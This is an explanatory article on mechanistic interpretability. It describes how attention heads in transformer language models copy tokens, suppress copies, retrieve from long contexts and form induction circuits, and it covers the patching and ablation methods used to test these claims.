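# Attention heads that copy, continue patterns and help with arithmetic, and whether such mechanisms support goals or causal simulation

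## How attention heads work and how claims about them are tested

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design from 2017, and attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Heads acquire their functions during training, which adjusts their numbers to improve the model's predictions, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each head does. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, have most often linked particular heads to copying a word, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier, and doing parts of simple arithmetic.

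### From a sentence to a prediction

The unfinished sentence "She won the Nobel Peace" should continue with "Prize". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invented a tiny circuit for the last two words so that they could work out what each kind of test would show when the true mechanism is known. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. Real circuits are much messier, but the invented one is enough to show how a transformer computes and how the tests work.

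The model first splits the sentence into tokens. For simplicity, we can treat each word as one token, though real models often split words into several. One large Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. GPT-2 small adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays available to all later ones unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

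Within each layer, the attention heads run first. A head can read from its own position and earlier ones, but not from later ones. In the invented circuit, head 0 of layer 0 (L0H0, counting from zero) is a previous-token head, which records at each position the token that came just before. At the position of "Peace", it adds a copy of the vector for "Nobel".

Next comes the MLP layer, which transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other:

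MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron in the layer uses one row of W_in to measure how well the vector x matches some pattern, then adds one column of W_out in proportion to the match. Neuron 42 of layer 1 (L1N42) is the other half of the circuit. Suppose it counts one point if "Nobel" is present in the vector and one if "Peace" is, then subtracts one. The result is 1 when both words are present and 0 when only one is, so the neuron acts as an AND gate. When active, it adds a vector that favours "Prize".

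After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model does this at every position, so it also predicts what follows "She", but the program uses only the prediction at the last position to continue the text. To produce another token, the program appends the chosen one and runs the model again.

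Since every component works by addition, the prediction comes apart into a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it in essence as

logits = W_U (token vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs)

so that each head has a direct contribution to the logit of "Prize" that a researcher can read off. (This ignores a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which for any fixed input does little more than multiply everything by a constant.) A head can also matter indirectly, by changing what later components compute. L0H0 is such a case: its effect on "Prize" runs through the neuron.

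### Inside one head

A head has four matrices of learned numbers. With three of them it turns the residual stream vector xᵢ at each position i into a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

These are short vectors, often of length 64 or 128. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of that length d:

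sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which add up to one over all positions m from the first up to i:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Finally the head averages the values with these weights, applies its fourth matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

In an invented example, if L0H0 at "Peace" gives "Nobel" a score of 4 and the other four tokens scores of 0, then "Nobel" gets a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4), about 0.93, and the other four share the remaining 0.07. The head can pick out the preceding position, whatever word is there, because the vectors encode position as well as identity. In some models, the position code consists of waves, so a shift of one place is a rotation, which a matrix can perform.

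Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, noticed that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. Substituting the first line into the others gives

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d,  with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ,  with W_OV = W_O W_V

The first pair is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second is its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. In L0H0, the QK circuit directs attention to the previous token and the OV circuit copies that token. The two circuits are independent, so a head with the same QK circuit but a different OV circuit would attend to "Nobel" just as strongly and write something different.

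The split also lets researchers run the model once, record all the attention weights, and then run it again with those weights frozen. Everything a head does is then linear, and in a model that has only attention layers, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. Researchers can also multiply out the OV circuit into a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, showing how attending to one affects the logit of the other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, too many for a person to read in full.

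Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them can use another's output. A head in a later layer can, because it computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, which by then includes the earlier outputs. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. After L0H0 has run, for example, the vector at "Peace" also carries the information "preceded by Nobel". A head in layer 1 whose keys respond to that information could attend, from any later point in the text, to whichever token followed "Nobel". This is K-composition, because the earlier head has changed a key. No head in layer 0 can find a token by its predecessor's identity in this way, since each vector there holds only its own token and position. In Q-composition the earlier head changes the query. In V-composition it changes the value, and the later head passes on information that the earlier one had already moved.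 The two OV matrices then multiply, and the pair behaves like a single head with a longer reach. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head, and they allow a deeper model to have much more elaborate attention patterns.

### Testing a claim about a head

Suppose nobody knows how the model gets to "Prize", and a researcher suspects that L0H0 moves "Nobel" to where it is needed. The easiest check is to look at the attention pattern. At "Peace" the head puts 0.93 of its weight on "Nobel", and on other sentences it also attends one place back. This fits the researcher's hypothesis, but the pattern shows only where the head attends, which the QK circuit determines. It doesn't show what the head wrote or whether any later component used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal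 importance. Composition makes patterns even harder to interpret, because the information at a position may have little to do with the token there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting heads, describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a" in "a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia onto the "a".

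A probe is a small classifier that tests what information a model's vectors contain. Here, the researcher would train it on the vectors at the second of two words, taken from many sentences just after layer 0, to tell whether the first word was "Nobel". High accuracy shows that the information is present. To check that the classifier isn't just able to fit any labels, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second one on random labels and reporting the difference in accuracy. No probe result can establish that the model uses the information. If the researcher deleted neuron L1N42, the model could no longer output "Prize", but this probe would score exactly as well as before.

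Getting evidence that a model uses a component requires interfering with the model. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what the model loses. Setting the output of L0H0 to zero lowers the logit of "Prize", so this prediction depended on the head. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's usual output as a baseline. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zeroing and switched to averages. If the average comes from many sentences of the form "She won the …", with different words filling the gap, the head's output keeps what those sentences share and loses only what is particular to this one. Even then, ablation alone doesn't identify which information mattered, because a head's output may reflect the text's language, grammar and topic all at once, and losing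 any of them could have made the prediction fail.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another input, to see whether the output changes accordingly. The experiment needs two prompts that differ in the feature being studied, such as "She won the Nobel Peace" and "She won the garden spoon". Heimersheim and Nanda call it noising when a value from the garden spoon run is put into the Nobel run, which tests whether the original value was necessary for predicting "Prize". Denoising puts a value from the Nobel run into the garden spoon run, which tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the prediction.

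Noising and denoising can identify different components, as the invented circuit shows. Noising identifies the vectors of both words, the head and the neuron, because spoiling any of them spoils the prediction. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron. Restoring L0H0's output puts "Nobel" onto the position of "spoon", but "Peace" is still missing, so the AND gate stays off. Restoring the neuron's output works because the neuron computed it in the Nobel run, where everything before it was intact. So a component can be sufficient in this sense and still be only the last step of the mechanism. With an OR gate, where either of two heads is enough for the prediction, noising one head at a time identifies neither, because the prediction survives as long as the other head is intact.

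These tests need a measure of how much the output changed. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, for instance "Prize" minus "Treaty". A component that raises the logits of all nouns equally doesn't change this difference. Probabilities can be more misleading, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

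Patching a component changes its effect on everything downstream, so it doesn't show whether L0H0 acts on the output directly or through the neuron, or whether the neuron gets "Peace" straight from the residual stream or through the head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed into a general formalism, is activation patching restricted to individual routes between components. In the example, the researcher could noise every route into the head and the neuron except three (from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron), and the model would still output "Prize". This result shows how the components are connected, and it is the strongest evidence of the five. Path patching also takes a lot of computation, because GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and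 each pair can connect through a query, a key or a value. Like every patching result, it holds for the prompts in the experiment, and the same head may behave differently on other text.

A newer method tries to trace all the steps behind a single prediction at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It is built from features, internal units of which only a few are active at a time and which a person can often label, for example as "Nobel Peace". For one prompt, they then freeze the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues did, and correct the substitute's errors so that the final output exactly matches the original model's. With the weights frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens. An attribution graph shows these contributions, and those to the output, as arrows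 whose strength is the activity of the source times the weight of the connection. For the example, it might show arrows from "Nobel" and from "Peace" to a "Nobel Peace" feature, and another from there to "Prize". A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the method prunes it, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by a fifth. The graph is still a hypothesis, since the substitute may reach the right answer in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph doesn't show why each head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began to address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by splitting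 attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

Which operations have researchers traced to attention heads with tests like these? Do any of these operations support a goal, meaning an internal state that specifies an outcome and steers behaviour towards it? Do any support a causal simulation, in which the model represents the state of a system and updates it by rules that still give the right result when someone intervenes on that system?

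## How heads copy words from the context

A head copies when it attends to a token and raises the probability that the same token comes next. If a story has mentioned "Mary" and a head attends back to her name, copying makes "Mary" more likely to come next. The QK circuit has to select a suitable token to repeat, and the OV circuit has to raise that token's logit. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in 2021, most heads used a large part of their capacity for copying and attended mainly to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next.

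### Recognising a copying head from its weights

Researchers can check the OV half without running the model on any text. They multiply out the table of token effects described earlier,

M = W_U W_OV W_E

where W_E is the embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting vector. Each column belongs to one attended token, and its entry on the diagonal is the effect on that token's own logit.

M has billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it by computing its eigenvalues. An eigenvector v is a mixture of tokens for which M v = λ v, so attending to the mixture changes the logits of that same mixture in proportion to the eigenvalue λ. If λ is positive, the tokens in the mixture raise one another's probability. The mixture can be as narrow as the capitalized and lowercase forms of one word, or as broad as all plural words. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues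 as positive ones, so a large majority of positive eigenvalues is strong evidence that the head learned to copy. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied.

Positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies on average, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal. For example, in an invented vocabulary of two tokens, attending to "tea" might add 4 to the logit of "tea" and subtract 3 from that of "milk", while attending to "milk" adds 2 to "tea" and subtracts 1 from "milk". Both eigenvalues are positive (1 and 2), yet attending to "milk" makes "milk" less likely. The test also ignores where the head attends, and it uses unmodified token embeddings, whereas a head in a late layer receives vectors that earlier layers have changed.

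Another difficulty is that heads move many things besides tokens. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that carried a mix of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. Such a head might well pass the eigenvalue test, since plural words would make other plural words more likely, but it doesn't repeat any particular word.

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used a stricter count in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They classed a head as copying if, for at least 15% of the tokens they tried, the token's own logit was at or near the top of its column. The scores predicted what heads in Llama-3.1 8B wrote on real prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 for copying names and about 0.75 for copying in general. In Pythia 12B, zeroing the heads with the highest name-copying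 scores cut accuracy on a name-copying task from 100% to 24%, while zeroing as many random heads left it at 100%. For general copying, accuracy fell less, to 68%. So the weights are a good guide to which heads copy, though they can't show when a head does so.

### Finding the name that appears once

The best-known copying mechanism completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this back from the output by path patching and arrived at 26 heads in seven classes:

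| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Record at "and" that "John" came just before |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second "John" to that "and" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer later heads away from "John" |
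| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Help to replace the name movers if those are missing |

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John", while induction heads locate it indirectly, using the output of the previous-token heads. Both groups encode that the name has occurred before, and where. At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and add this information to the residual stream, from which the name movers compute their queries. As a result, the name movers attend less to "John", put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of various names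 through the OV circuits of the three name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the word "John" or its location. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both had changed. The results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

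P is 1 if the location signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 for the original word, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The location matters more than twice as much as the word. It seems to be relative, since a longer opening to the sentence made no difference. So most of this circuit works out where to copy from, and copying in the strict sense happens only at the end.

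To test how complete the explanation is, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average and left the MLP layers running. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads for which they differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. So GPT-2 small has ways of finding the name that the circuit leaves out. The circuit also doesn't explain what the MLP layers contribute, and the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

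If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit implies, then repeating both names should cause errors, and it did. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time when "Mary had a good day" was inserted between the two clauses, but only 0.4% of the time when the inserted sentence was about John. This is good evidence for the mechanism. It also suggests that the mechanism is shallow, and that much of the model's success comes from counting mentions, which in these sentences gives the same answer as working out who receives the drink.

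A stripped-down version of indirect object identification needs far fewer heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models from scratch on sequences such as "John Mary John", followed by a marker after which the model should output "Mary". A model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%. A one-layer model with two heads got every answer right. Its first head attends to both opening names and writes roughly (right name + wrong name). Its second head writes roughly (right name − wrong name), so the wrong name cancels when the two outputs are added. The OV eigenvalues fit these roles, since the first head's are all positive and the second head's are mixed. A two-layer model with one head per layer did about as well by a different method, in which the second head's queries and values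 depend on the first head's output.

Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because those models have to learn many tasks at once. That may be right, but the small models in the comparison had an easier task. The names always appeared in the same positions, there were only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. GPT-2 small had never trained specifically on this task and handled varied sentences and a hundred names.

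### Heads that suppress copying

The two negative name movers were puzzling because they lowered the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained this by studying one of them, L10H7, on ordinary web text. Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict another "love" by copying it from the context. That prediction is part of the vector at "and", from which L10H7 computes its query, so the head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for "war". In the sentence about the store, the head lowers the logit of the right answer, "Mary", because earlier heads have just copied that word too.

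The weights support each step. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers the most. When the query consists of a prediction of some token, that token gets the highest attention score for 95.7% of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except lowering the logits of the tokens it attends to, and kept that effect only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's output. Because this figure covers general web text, it is better evidence of the head's overall role than a result from a handful of sentence templates would be. It doesn't show what determines how strongly the head suppresses tokens in a given context.

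Later work found suppression in other models, sometimes in a different form. Elhelo and Geva reported that 20% to 36% of the heads they could classify suppress something, which may be a related word rather than the attended one. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy suppression in small models that sort numbers. The suppressing head in these models runs in parallel with the copying head and doesn't receive its output, so it can't be correcting a mistake the copying head has already made. It seems instead to make small adjustments to the combined result.

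Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the two operations through training in saved versions of the Pythia models. On sentences like the one about the store, the 160-million-parameter model went through a phase of choosing the right name only 32% of the time, worse than guessing, even as its predictions on general text improved. Some of its heads were already copying the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin tested this almost directly against the definition of copying by changing only the name that these heads read at the first mention. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substitute.

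L8H9, the head that later did the most to suppress the repeated name, was almost inactive at that point. It put under 1% of its attention on the name's second mention, compared with 93% at the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted its final weights into the early model, the average logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85. L8H9 also lowers the repeated name's logit directly, unlike the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which work by redirecting other heads. Models can evidently solve the same task with different arrangements of copying and suppression.

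### Retrieval heads in long texts

Copying also matters when the answer to a question lies tens of thousands of tokens back. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked models about it. They scored each head by the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it helped copy, counting a token if the head attended to it most when the model was about to output it. Between 3% and 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and the researchers called these retrieval heads. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the test to below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less damage. The models remained fluent but could give wrong answers. For example, when asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, one suggested the Golden Gate Bridge, although the text recommended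 eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered the score by up to 23%.

The retrieval score doesn't measure what a head writes, so some high-scoring heads may attend to the right word while other heads copy it. The evidence that retrieval heads matter comes from masking them, and it applies to the group more than to any single head.

Results are similar in newer models. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), masking heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which also takes images, cut accuracy on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more to 9.1% for text and to zero for images. But there is weaker support for the idea that retrieval depends on a small, fixed set of heads. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) found that retrieval was concentrated in a few heads in Llama-3.1 but more spread out in Qwen3 and Olmo-3, where the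 remaining heads partly made up for masked ones. They also trained models toward their normal answers and away from answers produced with retrieval heads masked. This raised Llama's average score on tasks with 128,000 tokens from 46.4 to 48.7. For Qwen3, masking random heads instead of retrieval heads worked slightly better at that length.

The active heads also change from one output token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 13 retrieval heads were active at a time in Llama-3.1 8B, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. Masking the heads active at each moment did far more harm than masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores. Part of that gap is expected, because Lin and colleagues first ran each step to see which heads attended to the right token, and then masked those heads.

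Heads can also retrieve information without copying a token. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long passage. When Qwen3-8B answered without writing out any reasoning, some heads attended to many records at once from the position where the model gave its answer. Ablating these heads changed the count by 54.5% on average, compared with 4% for random heads from the same layers. The count need not appear anywhere in the passage, so the heads must be moving something other than the answer token.

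*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified retrieval heads in Llama-3.1 8B by picking the 16 heads that attended most strongly from a question to its answer, even when the model had processed the question and the text separately. In texts of 128,000 tokens, the 2,048 tokens these heads ranked highest included the answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for a standard keyword search. The heads also did better than keyword search when the question and the relevant passage shared no words, so they can use more than identical wording. Still, Ma and colleagues describe them as mainly token-matching heads, and in Llama and Mistral models they resemble induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

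## How heads continue a repeated sequence

In the text K M P Q R K, each letter stands for one token. If the pattern repeats, the next token will be M, because M followed K the first time. Researchers call the heads that predict M here "induction heads", by analogy with inductive reasoning, which uses what happened before to predict what will happen next.

### What counts as an induction head

Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in very small models in 2021 and at first used the name loosely for a cluster of related behaviours. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave a definition that also works for large models, because it depends only on what a head does when a sequence of random tokens repeats. An induction head must do prefix matching, which means that it attends from the current token to the token that followed it earlier in the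 sequence, so from the last K to M. It must also do copying, which means that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random to rule out other ways of getting the right answer. A plain copying head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, whether or not they ever followed the current one. Among random tokens, such a head is no more likely to copy M than P, Q or R. A model can also memorise word pairs during training, for example that "Peace" often follows "Nobel", but this doesn't help if K and M never appeared together in training. The induction rule works for any pair. In practice the separation isn't perfect, since Olsson and colleagues note that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of tokens.

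Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the usual measure of prefix matching as a short formula. The model reads n random tokens and then the same n tokens again, and

prefix-matching score = (1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1),  for i from n + 1 to 2n

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. The token at position i also occurred n places earlier, so i − n + 1 is the position just after that earlier occurrence. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. With n = 50, a head that spread its attention evenly over everything it could read would score about 0.014.

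Olsson and colleagues tested heads on 25 random tokens repeated four times, averaging over ten such sequences. One head in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, the latter on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores vary continuously between heads, so any cut-off is a matter of choice. A high prefix-matching score alone doesn't show that a head copies, because some of the larger models contained a few heads that attended to the right token and then lowered its logit.

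### The two-head circuit

To predict M, a head at the last K has to find a token by what came before it, so it relies on an earlier head to record that information. On K M P Q R K, the circuit works like this:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. At M it writes "preceded by K" into the residual stream, at P it writes "preceded by M", and so on up to the last K, where it writes "preceded by R".
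2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the last K. The query encodes the current token, K.
3. The induction head's keys encode what the previous-token head wrote. Only the key at M contains "preceded by K", so only M matches the query.
4. Suppose the match gives M a score of 8 and the other five positions, including the last K itself, get 0. Softmax then gives M an attention weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 5) = 2,981 / 2,986, or about 0.998.
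5. The OV circuit reads the identity of the token at that position, which is M, and raises M's logit.

If the program now appends M and runs the model again, the head at the new M attends to P, because P followed the earlier M. An induction head can reproduce a whole passage this way, one token at a time.

This is the K-composition described earlier, because the previous-token head has changed the induction head's keys. If x_K is the vector for the token K, the part of the score that matters is

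score = x_Kᵀ W_QK W_OV x_K / √d

with W_QK from the induction head and W_OV from the previous-token head. The product of the two matrices has to give a high score whenever the same token stands on both sides, whatever the token is. Olsson and colleagues could check this from the weights alone, using eigenvalues much as in the test for copying. In small attention-only models, the result agreed well with the prefix-matching score. This is strong evidence that the heads that behave like induction heads there also work by this mechanism. They had no comparable way to read the weights of models with MLP layers.

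Longer texts need sharper matching than this example. In a text of 3,000 tokens, a match score of 8 would give M only about half of the attention, because the other 2,999 positions each add a little to the denominator. If K has occurred twice, followed once by M and once by T, a head that compares only one token will split its attention between M and T. In practice, many induction heads make an approximate match over several preceding tokens, which can settle such cases, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough however many tokens have to match.

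### Why one layer is not enough, and a different design in GPT-2

In a one-layer model, the attention score between the last K and M can depend only on those two tokens and their positions. A head could learn a high score for this pair, but that would be a memorised table again, and the head would attend to M even if M had followed Q. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLP layers can do the induction task. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one needs to be, so a one-layer solution is possible in principle but impractical.

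Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at every position with the key one place earlier:

new kⱼ = λ kⱼ + (1 − λ) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a value of λ between 0 and 1 for each head. M's key now includes K's, so the head can find M without help from an earlier layer. Ordinary one-layer models never developed induction heads, but a one-layer model with smeared keys went through the same abrupt change in training as deeper models. A two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than usual. Because the change to the architecture was so small, these results are good evidence that one-layer models lack only information about the preceding token to form induction heads.

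GPT-2 seems to have another way of reaching M. An early head attends from the last K back to the first K and copies that token's position, 1, to the last K. The induction head's query shifts this by one, so the head attends to position 2, where M is. This is Q-composition, because the copied position acts as a pointer that changes the induction head's query. GPT-2 can do this because its residual stream includes position vectors. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained handle position differently, so they can't use this method. Both designs put the attention on M, so the prefix-matching score doesn't distinguish them. Olsson and colleagues describe the pointer version only briefly and without measurements, so it is unclear how much of GPT-2's induction depends on it.

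The standard circuit may also be incomplete in OLMoE, a newer model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that head L3H15 attends from a token to its earlier occurrence, as the early head in the pointer version does, but never showed the induction pattern itself. Yet zeroing this head lowered accuracy on an induction test with random tokens by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Xu treats finding the earlier occurrence as a step in induction. The standard two-head circuit has no such step, so OLMoE may partly rely on a mechanism closer to the pointer version, although an ablation can't establish that.

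### An abrupt change in training

Induction heads appear early in training and rather suddenly. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models across saved versions and found that, in those with more than one layer, prefix-matching scores rose sharply within a narrow window. The window fell between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in their larger models, perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training, and between 1 and 3 billion in the small ones. The training loss, which measures prediction error, has a visible bump in the same window, the only time when its improvement speeds up instead of slowing down. The timing for the larger models is approximate because they had at most 15 saved versions of each.

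Predictions for individual tokens changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" once it had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. In the same window, the gap between how well models predicted the 50th and 500th tokens of a text widened sharply. Olsson and colleagues used this gap to measure in-context learning, in the broad sense of predicting better as the text gets longer, and proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most of it.

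The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens isn't a constant of nature. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different settings and found that two of these predict when induction heads start to form: the number of texts the model processes before each update of its weights (B) and the length of each text in tokens (C). Their fitted formula comes to

training tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

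With texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 texts and about 410 million for batches of 512. The larger batches need more text but fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and accounting for model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, didn't improve the prediction.

### Why the change is abrupt

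Versions of a model saved during training show when a circuit forms but not why. Ablating a head in a finished model does not explain this either, as Barez and colleagues point out, because it shows only that the finished model needs the head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, therefore intervened during training. Their small two-layer models saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The models had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. For a long time the models only guessed between the two labels in the sequence, with 50% accuracy. Then accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

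Singh and colleagues broke the circuit into five steps:

- The early head attends to the previous token.
- It copies that token's information to the current position.
- The later head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
- It matches the query to the right key.
- It copies the label to the output.

They then held some of these steps at their ideal values throughout training, which they call clamping, and watched how the model learned the rest. When the early head's attention was perfect from the start, the sudden jump remained. When the model was given everything needed for matching and had to learn only the copying, it improved smoothly. When it was given the copying instead, there was still a short plateau and a jump, which nearly disappeared once they also supplied the early head's output. They concluded that the previous-token part, the matching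 and the copying have to develop together.

Each of the three parts is easy to learn by itself, but training plateaus because their effects multiply. As a rough illustration, if each part has reached a tenth of its final strength, the whole circuit works at a thousandth of its final strength. Doubling one part brings the circuit only to two thousandths, so training has little to reinforce. Once all three parts are moderately strong, improving any one of them strengthens the circuit much more. More kinds of characters in the data slowed the matching but not the copying, while more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. Researchers had mostly thought of the matching as the difficult part, so the finding that copying contributes to the delay was new.

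Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the mathematics for an even simpler model of the same kind of task. They proved that under idealised conditions, including all weights starting at zero, training can change the network in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, three of these were enough to form an induction head, and they correspond to the three parts that Singh and colleagues identified. The head formed slightly faster when only these three could change.

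They also proved that the parts develop in a fixed order, almost the reverse of the order in which they run. Copying to the output develops first. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, including the right label, so copying that average already helps a little. Matching develops next, because even with untrained attention, the vector at each label contains a faint trace of the item before it, which the later head can match. Attention to the previous token develops last. It develops quickly because the rest of the circuit can already use it. The total time grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs.

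That rule doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models. Aoyama and colleagues found that these models formed induction heads after fewer updates when trained on longer texts. They suggest that longer texts make the right token harder to find, as in the simple task, but also supply more tokens per update and more repetitions to learn from. In natural language, these benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

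### The training data behind induction heads

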